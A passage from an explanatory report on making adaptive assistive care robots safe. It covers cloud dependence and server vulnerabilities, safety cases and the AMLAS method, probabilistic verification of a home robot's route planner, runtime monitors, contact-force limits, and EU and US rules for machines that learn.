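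Learning how hard to press on someone's lips is riskier, because a local mistake may hurt the person before the robot has learned anything. Simulations by Hinckeldey and colleagues suggest that a shared model should also be trained on data from varied people. A fleet that mostly served the easiest customers would provide plenty of data but not that variety.

### When the server fails or closes

Central services can fail even when nothing is wrong with what the robots have learned. In April 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about the server that manages Aethon's TUG delivery robots in hospitals. Cynerio, a security company, had found five vulnerabilities, the worst of which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The agency warned that an attacker could disable the system, take full control of the robots' functions or obtain sensitive information.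 Aethon fixed the vulnerabilities in a software update, and the agency said it knew of no public attacks that used them.

Anyone who controlled the TUG robots' server could command them all without breaking into each one separately. The robots carry supplies, so an attacker could have blocked a corridor or delayed medicine. The same weakness in a server that commanded lifting robots would be much more dangerous.

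Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, relied on its maker's cloud servers for conversation. In December 2024 the company, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and that Moxie would stop working without those servers. Embodied later offered OpenMoxie, software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home. A child whose Moxie stopped working could lose a companion. If a feeding arm shut down in the same way, someone who relied on it would lose the ability to eat without a carer, and might have already given up some paid care because of the arm.

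Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise that a robot's core functions should keep working without a network, and that the robot should tell people which services are unavailable. The hospital feeding robot in *RAF-HI*, by contrast, relied on a network for core functions. It used GPT-4o to help identify food and Google's Gemini Live to understand spoken requests, both of which run on their makers' servers.

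*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot team, July 2026) proposes a compromise called PHILIA. A central assistant remembers people's preferences, interprets their requests and makes plans for several robots, while each robot handles its own sensing, navigation, movement and safety checks. The assistant can ask a robot to fetch a cup but cannot control its motors directly. Its memories are plain text files that people can read and edit, which would make a wrong belief about someone easier to find and delete than if it were stored in a neural network.

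The main test used 483 phrases in Chinese and English to check how the assistant directs requests. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model in the deployed version, never classified ordinary conversation as a command to a robot. It chose the right skill for 92 per cent of robot requests. When people named a particular robot, it identified the right one 83 per cent of the time, which would mean 11 errors in 65 requests. The team also demonstrated household jobs such as tidying a table, but did not test PHILIA in a care setting.

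Dividing the work this way should limit the damage from a central failure, since a robot that loses contact with the assistant still has its own safety checks. But a compromised assistant could still send harmful requests that pass each robot's physical safety checks, such as taking away someone's walking frame. Spoken stop commands also pass through the assistant. Simple ones took about a thousandth of a second to recognise, although the team timed only five simple requests. Phrases that needed the full language model took a median of 3.6 seconds, during which an arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 36 cm. In a home with two robots, the assistant might also stop the wrong one. A care robot would therefore need a stop control that acts directly on the machine, like the emergency button within reach of FEAST's users.

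## Formal verification and safety cases

Regulators, hospitals and families must decide whether to allow a robotic feeding arm long before it has served thousands of meals. Industries such as nuclear energy and air-traffic control base similar decisions on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A mathematical proof can supply some of the evidence. Safety cases and proofs work best for machines that stay the same after approval, but an adaptive robot keeps changing.

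### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, scope, evidence and arguments. For a feeding arm, the objective might be that it injures its user less than once in a given number of years. The scope might be one adult who sits upright, eats soft food and can press a stop button, with a carer in the next room. The evidence would include test results, but these are not a safety case without an argument explaining why they are enough to support the objective.

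The scope of a safety case matters as much as its tests. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that safety arguments hold only while their stated context and assumptions do. If the case for a feeding arm assumes that a carer is present and the user sits upright, it no longer covers the meal when the carer goes out or the user has to eat lying back after an illness, even though the arm has not changed.

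The developer normally writes the safety case and also wants the approval. Critics say safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. A reviewer therefore has to look for hazards the developer left out, as well as check those in the safety case.

According to the University of York, the team behind CHIRON, the ceiling-mounted robot for frail older adults, looked for hazards by running workshops with hospital and residential care providers and interviewing occupational therapists. The team turned their answers into scenarios of use, then combined these with an Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis to produce safety requirements. This analysis surveys what the robot may encounter in its surroundings, including things unrelated to its task, such as a pet or a visitor's walking stick.

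CHIRON's learned software was less advanced than its requirements. Its preliminary models could detect the stages of standing up from a chair and the movement patterns of two people. Two people are too few to show whether the software would detect that a third was about to fall.

### From a hazard to something an engineer can test

A hazard analysis for a feeding arm might include the following rows. The figures are illustrative.

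| Hazard | Possible cause | Safety requirement | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork hits her eye | Camera loses sight of her face | Arm stops within 3 cm of losing sight of it | Measured stopping distances with glare or a hand in front of the camera | She jerks forward during those 3 cm |
| She chokes | Next bite arrives before she has swallowed | Arm waits for her signal before each bite | Observed meals, with a swallowing specialist present | She signals too early |
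| Arm overrides a refusal | It has learned to treat knocks as tremor | Arm withdraws after two pushes in a row, whatever it has learned | Recorded pushes replayed to every software version | Her push is too weak to register |
| Food burns her mouth | Meal comes straight from a microwave | Arm picks up nothing above a set temperature | Temperature tests on mixed dishes | Hot centre under a cool surface |

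The first requirement is useful because an engineer can measure it. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 2 cm if its software takes 0.2 seconds to notice that the face has gone, which leaves 1 cm for braking. If an update raises that delay to 0.35 seconds, the arm travels 3.5 cm before it starts to brake and so fails the requirement.

The rule about refusals protects her but also makes her miss some meals. If her tremor knocks the spoon on half of its approaches, two consecutive approaches will both end in a knock a quarter of the time, and the arm will withdraw although she is hungry. Going without food is also a harm, so it needs its own row.

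### Safety cases for learned software

A reviewer can check ordinary software against its specification, but a neural network learns from examples, so much of its intended behaviour has to be defined through those examples. AMLAS, a method by Paterson and colleagues, builds a safety case for such a component in six stages. For the software that finds the diner's face, the stages would be as follows.

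1. Decide what the component does and which of the robot's safety requirements depend on it.
2. Turn those requirements into figures for the component, such as the longest it may take to notice a lost face.
3. Justify the choice of training and test images, including images of people with tremor or unusual posture.
4. Train the component and record the design choices.
5. Have an independent team test it on difficult, realistic cases that the developers have not seen.
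6. Check it on the actual robot and monitor it in use.

A failure at any stage of AMLAS can send the developers back to an earlier one. A companion method, SACE, has eight stages and covers the whole system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains that SACE sits above AMLAS. A care robot needs both methods because a face detector can meet all its requirements while the arm that uses it is still dangerous.

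The example cases on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page concern wildfire alerts, emergency braking for pedestrians, and treatment advice for sepsis. The sepsis system is the closest to an assistive care robot, but it only recommends doses, whereas a feeding arm acts on its own output without a doctor reviewing it first.

AMLAS mainly covers software trained once on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot has no fixed set of training examples, because its own actions determine what it observes next. The simulator used for training therefore has to be accurate and complete enough to serve as the data. The verification team writes its own test plan, which the developers cannot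 see while they build the robot.

The team demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, running out of energy or spending too long in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 | No more than 10% |
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
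| Verification team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every general test but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues sensibly conclude that the developers should revise their plans. Similarly, a feeding arm could pass tests with typical diners and then fail with the woman who has a tremor.

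Even the passing results are less conclusive than they appear. A result of 60.2 per cent from 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60 per cent. The second requirement sets a limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the table gives an average of 16, which can include many missions that exceeded the limit.

The formal part of the paper uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but its formula for the first requirement sets a minimum probability of 60 per cent for code 2. As written, this requires the vehicle to crash in most missions. The reported results make sense, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up. But a model checker would have accepted the formula, so someone other than its author should compare each formula with the requirement it represents.

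### Why testing alone falls short

The simplest evidence for a feeding robot would be a long run of meals in which nobody got hurt. At 90 bites a day it delivers 32,850 a year. Suppose its developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it causes fewer than one harm per user-year. If each bite has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n bites is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. With p = 1/32,850, that means about 98,550 harm-free bites, or three years of meals for one person. Thirty-six robots could deliver them in a month.

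If one harm occurred during the test, the developer would need about 156,000 bites to support the same claim. One harm a year is far too many if the harm is choking. The developer would need nearly ten million harm-free bites to show that choking occurs less than once in 100 user-years.

Existing studies are far from these numbers. In Nanavati and colleagues' campus study, the robot tried to pick up food 182 times. Even if every attempt had ended in a harmless bite, the study would have ruled out only harm rates above about one in 61 bites, or one and a half harms a day.

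The calculation also assumes that every bite is an independent trial under the same conditions. A year of feeding yogurt to a calm diner is poor evidence about feeding noodles to someone with a tremor. Paterson and colleagues accept that tests are unlikely to cover everything in most real systems, and recommend adding other kinds of verification.

Changing a robot's policy weakens the evidence collected before the change. If a manufacturer updates a fleet of 36 robots every month, the fleet has barely enough time to complete the test on one version before the next replaces it. If each robot learns from its own user, the robots no longer behave alike, so the developer can't simply pool the data from their meals. One robot delivers about 2,740 bites in a month. A month without harm would rule out only rates above 36 harms a year for that robot, which may have changed again by then.

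If the robot has only learned to wait a second longer between bites, most of the earlier tests remain relevant. But somebody has to explain why the change is harmless, which may be hard with a retrained neural network. Simulation could test a million bites overnight, but Erickson and colleagues' virtual-reality trials showed that policies with similar scores in simulation can perform very differently with real people.

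### York's route planner

A proof can cover every sequence of events that a model allows, including rare ones that a trial would miss. The University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* project used this approach for TIAGo, a wheeled robot that moves around a home and can talk and handle objects with its arm. The project describes its users as people with mild cognitive and motor impairments. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues previewed the robot's planner in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (2022), and the journal version, *Adaptive planning for assistive-care robotic missions*, appeared in March 2026.

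The planner represents the home as a graph. Nodes are places where the robot may stop, and an edge joins two places if the robot can travel directly between them. The simulated home in the preview has five rooms and 30 nodes. Each edge has a distance and a risk level, which stands for three probabilities:

- the robot gets through;
- it stays where it is for the moment;
- it fails in a way that ends the mission.

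The planner finds routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total weight. It runs one search for the shortest route and a modified search for the route most likely to succeed. Dijkstra's algorithm adds the weights of the edges along a route, whereas success probabilities multiply. A common solution is to give each edge a weight of −ln(probability), since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

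Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen by a clear hallway or through a cluttered living room.

| Route | Length | Success on each edge | Success for the trip | Total cost, −ln | All ten of ten trips succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 12 m | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.74 |
| Living room | 7 m | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.157 | 0.21 |

A robot that made ten trips a day would complete about three days in four without a failure if it used the hallway, but only one day in five if it went through the living room. The hallway route is five metres longer, but the reduction in failures easily justifies the extra distance.

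In the preview, the planner chooses whichever of its two routes has the higher probability of success, regardless of length. It would choose a 100-metre detour with a probability of 0.971 over the 12-metre hallway. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes the later planner as balancing safety against efficiency, which is more practical when someone is waiting for a drink.

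Before choosing, the planner builds a model of each route and passes it to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM computes the probability that the robot eventually arrives. This can differ from the simple product in the table, because some failures are only delays. Suppose the riskiest living-room edge has a 0.90 chance of success, a 0.08 chance of a delay and a 0.02 chance of a failure that ends the trip. If the robot can keep trying, its chance of eventually getting through is

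0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02) = 0.978

The planner uses another search to predict the person's route, assuming that she will take the shortest path to her destination, and raises the risk on edges where she and the robot might meet. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' examples, her predicted path cut the success probability of the robot's best route from 97 to 40 per cent, and the planner then found another route at about 96 per cent. A separate number between 0 and 1 describes how unpredictable she is, and the planner also considers where she might go if she leaves the predicted path.

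If the next step's probability of success is below 0.9, the robot waits or asks her to move out of its way. This threshold limits the risk of a single step but not of a whole trip. A trip of ten steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success, would have only a 35 per cent chance of finishing without a failure, so the robot also needs the check on the complete route.

### Results in simulation and on the TIAGo

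Hamilton and colleagues simulated a patrol of the home about 25,000 times at each of 11 levels of unpredictability. Four of the levels show the pattern.

| Unpredictability of the person | Missions completed | Missions in which the robot asked her to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 94.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 24% |

The completion rate does not measure safety, because the table of results combines two kinds of failed mission. A mission failed if the robot waited for ten steps in a row or had a failure that ended the mission. Waiting is often the right thing for a robot to do near an unpredictable person, so some of these failed missions may have been safe.

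A very predictable person could also make missions fail. At level 0 she moved only when asked, and the robot could get stuck if she was in the middle of the home. Missions with five requests succeeded 3 per cent of the time at level 0, compared with 83 per cent at level 0.3, when she was more likely to wander off.

Asking the person to move is a weakness in a robot for frail people. At most levels of unpredictability, the robot did this in roughly half of its patrols. Walking across a room may be more dangerous for a frail person than anything the robot does, but the pass and fail criteria would not count a fall on the way.

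The later work added trials with a real TIAGo in a home-like setting. Stefanakos reports that the robot travelled between rooms, fetched objects and changed its route when the planner predicted a conflict. When the person did not behave as predicted, the robot's sensors and safety mechanisms still prevented collisions. The trials are evidence that the planner works on a real robot, but they do not show how reliably, because Stefanakos does not report how many trials, completed missions or near misses there were.

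### What the proof covers

PRISM's answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the true success rate on the best hallway edge were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the chance of ten successful trips would be 0.49 rather than 0.74, and the model checker could not detect the error. The call for papers *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care* lists estimating the probability of unintended behaviour by robots and people among the topics that need research.

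Hamilton and colleagues also analyse only navigation, not what the robot does when it arrives, such as identifying and picking up an object, so a proof that it will probably reach the cooker is no evidence that it can carry a pan of hot soup.

The model of the person is the weakest part. It assumes she cooperates with requests and takes the shortest path. Someone with dementia may set off for the kitchen, forget why and turn back, or may not understand "please wait on the right". The unpredictability setting allows for some of this, but somebody still has to choose its value for each person.

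Stefanakos answers that the system uses its predictions mainly to save time and relies on its sensors to avoid collisions. This is a good design because a wrong prediction need not hurt anyone. It also means that, in a safety case, the proof supports only a claim about completing missions, while the claim that the robot will not run into a person depends on tests of the sensors and brakes. Paterson and colleagues require a separate argument that any formal model represents both the software and its surroundings well enough. For York's planner, that argument would have to include observations of the people who will live with the robot.

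### Evidence that depends on the training partner

A safety case that relied on a co-optimised robot's test scores would assume that real patients help it as its simulated partner did.

The best remedy is to test the robot with people who took no part in its training and whom its developers did not select. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues' version of the method, the independent verification team would run these tests, and it could take some test cases from a search such as RIGID. The delivery vehicle example shows that hidden, targeted tests can find problems the developers missed, as does Hinckeldey and colleagues' finding that robots did significantly worse with people they had not trained with. Neither result shows how many such tests a care robot must pass before a patient can rely on it.

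The team must also state in the safety case's scope which partners it tested. If it tested only people who can hold their heads up, the safety case should exclude everyone else until the team has tested them too.

### When the person changes in response

A person may behave differently after a month with a robot than she did in the trials. If York's robot often asks her to move, she may start to step aside as soon as she hears it coming, onto the route that the planner had predicted would be clear. A diner who has come to trust a feeding arm may lean in earlier, so the arm has less room to stop.

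Paterson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind a deployment and monitoring whether they still hold. For York's planner, the developers might record the assumption that her unpredictability is no higher than 0.2. If her walks over several weeks fitted a value of 0.6 better, the earlier results would no longer apply, and the developers would have to reopen the safety case.

There is some evidence that monitoring a system during deployment helps. When a team used AMLAS for software that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, monitoring revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reconsidered its hazard analysis. Unlike that software, a care robot can learn from its users and push against them, so it would probably need more frequent checks.

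Monitoring can also detect a change without identifying its cause. If the diner leans in earlier, she may trust the arm more, or she may have become weaker and be slumping forward. Greater trust might justify slowing the arm's approach, but weakness needs a visit from a clinician.

### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* is a separate, simpler mechanism that tracks the robot in use and slows, stops or overrides it when it reaches a limit. Its main advantage for an adaptive robot is that it can stay fixed while the policy changes. Engineers can then test the monitor thoroughly once, if updates cannot alter it and the hardware stays the same.

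Suppose a feeding arm makes one dangerous approach in 10,000 bites, and a monitor misses one dangerous approach in 100. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous approach gets past the monitor once in a million bites, or about once in 30 years at 90 bites a day. But if the arm's control policy and the monitor use the same camera, glare could make both fail at once, and the rate could be close to one in 10,000 bites, or more than three a year. A force sensor or mechanical limit that works without the camera would give much better protection.

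A monitor can also stop the arm unnecessarily. If it stops one safe bite in 100, the diner will have about one false alarm a day. She may put up with that, but ten a day could lead a carer to switch the monitor off.

Monitors of this kind are still rare in the related field of surgical robotics. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found formal safety guarantees or runtime shielding in fewer than 3 per cent of applied studies. It also describes a newer design in which the monitor learns, through reinforcement learning, when to switch to a backup controller. Such a monitor may catch subtler problems than a fixed limit, but it is another learned component that needs its own safety case.

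Another approach is to have the robot estimate its own uncertainty and hand over control when the estimate is too high. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* presents this kind of safeguard as an extra layer. According to the paper, it cannot replace certified low-level safety mechanisms or human oversight, and its estimates may be less reliable in situations its calibration did not cover. A care robot often most needs help in such situations, for example when it first feeds a patient whose movements are unusual.

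*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates *action safety*, which concerns physical limits, from *decision safety*, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in context, and also includes human-centred safety. For example, a robot can stay within its force limits and still hand someone the wrong medicine. The distinction is useful because an engineer can measure force directly, but judging whether the medicine is right requires knowledge of the patient.

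### Limits on what a robot may learn

Developers can keep a personalised robot close to the one they tested by deciding in advance what it may change. A feeding arm might be allowed to learn the order in which someone likes to eat and to set its pause between bites anywhere from one to eight seconds, but not to change its maximum force or the number of pushes that make it withdraw.

For choosing these limits, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* that a robot should have to perform well before it may act, but that its freedom should also depend on how recoverable its mistakes are. A mistake is recoverable if people can detect it, interrupt it, and reverse or treat it, and if its consequences are limited. A badly ordered meal meets all these conditions. Food in the airway may not, so the arm should not learn by experiment how soon to offer the next bite to someone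 who has trouble swallowing.

Liu and Liu apply the idea to a machine that repositions patients. If it fails the criteria for recovery, the hospital must restrict it, redesign it or refuse permission. They acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in practice, but it addresses a weakness of approval based only on success rates, since two robots that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm.

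Limits on adaptation make testing easier because developers can examine the whole permitted range instead of one setting. With two adjustable numbers, such as speed and pause length, they can test the extremes and many points in between. This works much less well if learning changes thousands of weights in a neural network, because no short list of extreme settings covers what the network may do.

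### Verifying the robot again after it changes

York's planner already does a form of re-verification in use, because it calls PRISM for new routes as the person moves. This is feasible because the model of a home has only a few dozen places. Paterson and colleagues note that formal methods cannot yet handle many of the neural networks used in industry, even just to show that small changes in the input leave the output unchanged.

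For now, a practical approach would combine small proofs with repeated tests. Each time a feeding arm's policy changed, the software could prove that the arm's path still stayed below the diner's eyes, then replay recorded pushes and head movements in simulation. If the new policy failed either check, the arm would keep the old one. AMLAS requires something similar, since its deployment checks apply to every update as well as the first release.

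Replaying recordings is limited because the recorded person cannot react to the new policy. If the arm always paused near her mouth under the old policy, the recordings don't show what she would do if it kept moving. A change to the timing of the approach therefore needs to be tested at supervised meals, while a change to the order of foods probably does not.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a robotic arm pushes food at a woman who was trying to refuse it. The developers may have simulated refusals badly, the manufacturer may have released a faulty update, or a carer may have set the wrong limit. The arm may also have learned from her earlier knocks that she did not mind. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, warns that accountability may be split between human oversight and system malfunction when people and machines share control.

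Human supervision of the arm only helps if the supervisor can act in time. A carer who takes one second to press a stop button cannot prevent a collision when the fork is 5 cm from the diner's eye and moving towards it at 10 cm per second. Liu and Liu argue that human control should be placed where it can change the outcome. For a feeding arm, a carer could approve the limits before the meal, and an automatic stop could cover the last few centimetres.

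Records can help establish what went wrong. Imrie and colleagues want logs to cover sequences of events, because an action by a learned policy may make sense only in light of earlier events. For the arm, a useful record would include the software version, the learned settings, the limits in force and the diner's signals. Neither their paper nor Liu and Liu's tests whether such records help investigators reach better conclusions. A detailed log of the diner's meals also intrudes on her privacy.

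Developers could start by reporting failures more openly. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review of robots built on large general-purpose models, found that few studies systematically report how the robots fail or how carers should step in when a robot is uncertain. Without that information, a care home cannot train its staff to supervise these robots.

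### Staged release and the six gates

Developers can also limit harm by giving a robot more freedom in stages. *Retired medical simulation manikins as a development platform for physically assistive robots* proposes starting with conversation, then moving through sensing and guided contact to active physical help. Each stage has entry and exit criteria that an independent team can check. The project has demonstrated only the first stage, a talking manikin with about $1,200 of added parts. This is reasonable evidence that a hospital can begin cheaply, but the stages in which the robot touches people are still only planned.

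*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, a Perspective article in *npj Health Systems*, proposes a broader scheme. According to Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, the scheme combines six gates with safeguards for the whole life of a robot. It requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. Testers should also try to trick the robot's model with misleading text, images and sounds, and the robot should have runtime protection.

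The framework's strength is that it treats cyberattacks and software faults as possible causes of the same physical injury. A conventional hazard analysis might consider a worn motor but overlook a forged instruction to move a patient. The framework also sensibly considers images and sounds, because a care robot takes in much more than typed commands.

The evidence behind it is thin, as expected of a Perspective, which makes an argument rather than reporting a trial. Its clearest medical example is SRT-H, a robot that did the clipping and cutting for gallbladder removal on eight organs taken from pigs. According to the article, robots with substantial independence are not yet in routine clinical use, so hospitals have little experience for judging the gates.

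An adaptive robot would also need a rule for when it must pass through the gates again. A hospital might let a feeding arm change its pause between bites without further review, but require new simulated tests when the arm learned a different way to approach the mouth, and supervised meals before it served a patient with a new kind of impairment.

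## Standards and law

Hospitals can choose whether to release robots in stages, but manufacturers must meet legal requirements before selling any. The evidence they need depends mainly on what they claim the robot is for. Legislators wrote most of these rules for machines that stay the same after sale, and have only recently added provisions for machines that learn.

In the European Union, the maker of an ordinary machine assesses its risks, reduces them, tests the result and records everything in a technical file. The maker then declares that the machine complies with the law and adds the CE mark. Usually no outsider checks the file before sale. For some riskier categories, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, must examine the product first. Makers of medical devices must also supply clinical evidence and keep collecting data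 after sale.

Following a technical standard is voluntary, but it makes approval easier. If the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Medical device or machine

EU law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating disease or compensating for a disability. An exoskeleton sold for walking therapy after a stroke is therefore a medical device, while a robot that carries meals is treated as a machine. A single product line can include both medical and non-medical versions. Cyberdyne's HAL exoskeleton, for example, has a medical version, which Japan approved in 2015 for people with certain neuromuscular diseases, and other versions for everyday support.

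A feeding arm is harder to classify. It is probably a medical device if its maker sells it to people with quadriplegia as a replacement for lost arm function, but the maker of a similar arm could describe it as a kitchen aid. Even as a medical device, an arm that only carries food would probably fall into the EU's lowest risk class, where makers certify most products themselves. A therapy exoskeleton would usually need assessment by a notified body. Yet a feeding arm can make someone choke, so the risk classes don't closely match the dangers of care.

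The United States also regulates these devices according to their intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts simple eating and dressing aids from review before sale but requires clearance for powered leg exoskeletons. A companion robot sold without medical claims is a consumer product, so no federal agency approves it before sale.

### Which standards cover care robots

ISO 13482, the main standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. Its revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. In June 2026, ISO's page for the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, listed it as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, adds material on physical contact, and still excludes medical applications.

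The 2014 edition covers robots that carry people, but the draft published as ISO's *Robotics* (2024) contains no requirements for transporting people. If the final text keeps that exclusion, robots that bear a person's whole weight may no longer be covered by the standard that fitted them best.

Rehabilitation robots have a medical standard, IEC 80601-2-78, first published in 2019. It adds to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, and covers robots that help to rehabilitate or assess patients, or that compensate for or alleviate their impairments. It excludes personal care robots, so a maker has to determine which kind of robot it has built to know whether the standard applies.

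Standards for robots that balance are much less advanced. ISO project 25785-1 covers legged and wheeled robots that have to keep themselves upright, but only industrial ones. The comment period on its working draft closed in June 2025. Another ISO working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common rules for industrial and service robots used by people of any age or ability, but it excludes medical devices. There would therefore be no dedicated standard for what happens when a humanoid that helps residents out of their chairs falls over.

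| Standard | Covers | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; service robots in the revision | 2014 edition; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Rehabilitation and similar medical robots | Published in 2019 |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Working draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

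### How hard a robot may press

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people were written for factories. ISO published them in 2016 in an annex to ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed this specification, and the limits are now in part 2 of that standard. They cover two kinds of contact, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy. In *quasi-static* contact the robot clamps a body part, and in *transient* contact it pushes a body part that can move aside.

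These are some of the 2016 limits.

| Body region | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped | Force in a brief knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No value; designers should avoid contact |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² at the breastbone | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180 to 190 N/cm² | 320 N |

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. The face limit of 65 newtons is roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg mass, and 65 times the force at which Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm stops. For a fork, the pressure limit is tighter. If a single prong touches the cheek over one square millimetre, the limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre allows only 1.1 newtons. Makers can measure the force and pressure of such contacts using the methods in ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring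 forces and pressures* (2023).

The pressure limits come from researchers at the University of Mainz, who pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Taken literally, pain began at or below the limit in about three-quarters of the measurements. The force limits come from a review of earlier literature.

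The Mainz study did not include frail people. Hamad and colleagues reviewed research that included older cadavers, which can show when a bone breaks but not when contact hurts. Neither kind of data covers a living 85-year-old with thin skin, or someone who cannot feel pain in her legs. The limits also apply to single contacts, while a washing robot may rub the same patch of skin every day.

The higher limits for brief knocks apply only if the person can move away. Someone whose head is resting on a pillow may not be able to, so a developer should probably treat nearly all contact in bed as clamping.

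These limits do not legally apply to care robots. The original specification applies only to industrial robots, although its principles may be useful elsewhere (ISO, 2016). The new ISO 10218-2 excludes medical uses, healthcare, and any setting open to the public or to adults who are not at work. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 states that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain and injury from impacts existed at the time. Manufacturers can start from the factory limits, but they need their own evidence that these are low enough for their users.

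### Europe's rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It contains the most specific rules on adaptation that a care robot is likely to meet. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", its maker must assess the hazards that could arise as its behaviour develops in the intended way. The control system must meet several further conditions:

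- it keeps the machine within a defined task and movement space;
- it prevents changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes that the machine makes while learning;
- it allows people to correct the machine at any time in order to keep it safe;
- it can record how safety software reached its decisions, with the data kept for a year.

Other provisions suit care robots well, although legislators probably had factories in mind. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger a protective movement first. A lifting robot could lower a patient onto the bed before shutting down. Makers must also address psychological stress from working with the machine and, where relevant, have the machine explain what it is about to do. The loss of a network connection must not create a hazard. A feeding arm that stopped safely when its maker shut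 down the server would satisfy that rule, even though its user could no longer eat without help.

A self-evolving system needs assessment by a notified body only if it uses machine learning to perform a *safety function*, meaning one that protects people from a risk. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that makers cannot avoid this assessment. The European Union justifies it by citing such systems' opacity and dependence on data, and exempts software that cannot learn.

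This rule leaves a gap for feeding arms. Suppose a learned policy decides when and how the spoon approaches, and a fixed circuit stops the arm above a certain force. The maker can self-certify this arm because only the circuit formally performs a safety function, and the circuit cannot learn. The rule sensibly encourages makers to use fixed monitors, but a force limit cannot detect an arm that gently keeps offering food to someone who has refused it. The list of riskier machines also leaves out robots that lift someone from a bed, because it includes devices for lifting people only if they could fall more than three metres.

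The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers systems that learn before sale and then run with fixed settings, as most machine-learning systems do. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a reading based on capability, under which some of these systems would qualify. Under a narrower reading, only a robot that keeps learning after sale would qualify. A robot trained with a simulated partner, its settings then fixed, might qualify under the first reading but not the second.

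Official guidance may settle the question, but it is incomplete. IBF Solutions reports that on 5 November 2026 the Machinery Expert Group approved some draft chapters of a guide, which may still change. The narrower reading seems to fit the exemption for software that cannot learn better. Under that reading, however, a co-optimised robot would avoid special scrutiny in Europe because its maker had stopped the training, even though it would keep the behaviour it learned from its simulated partner.

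### What the 2026 amendment changed

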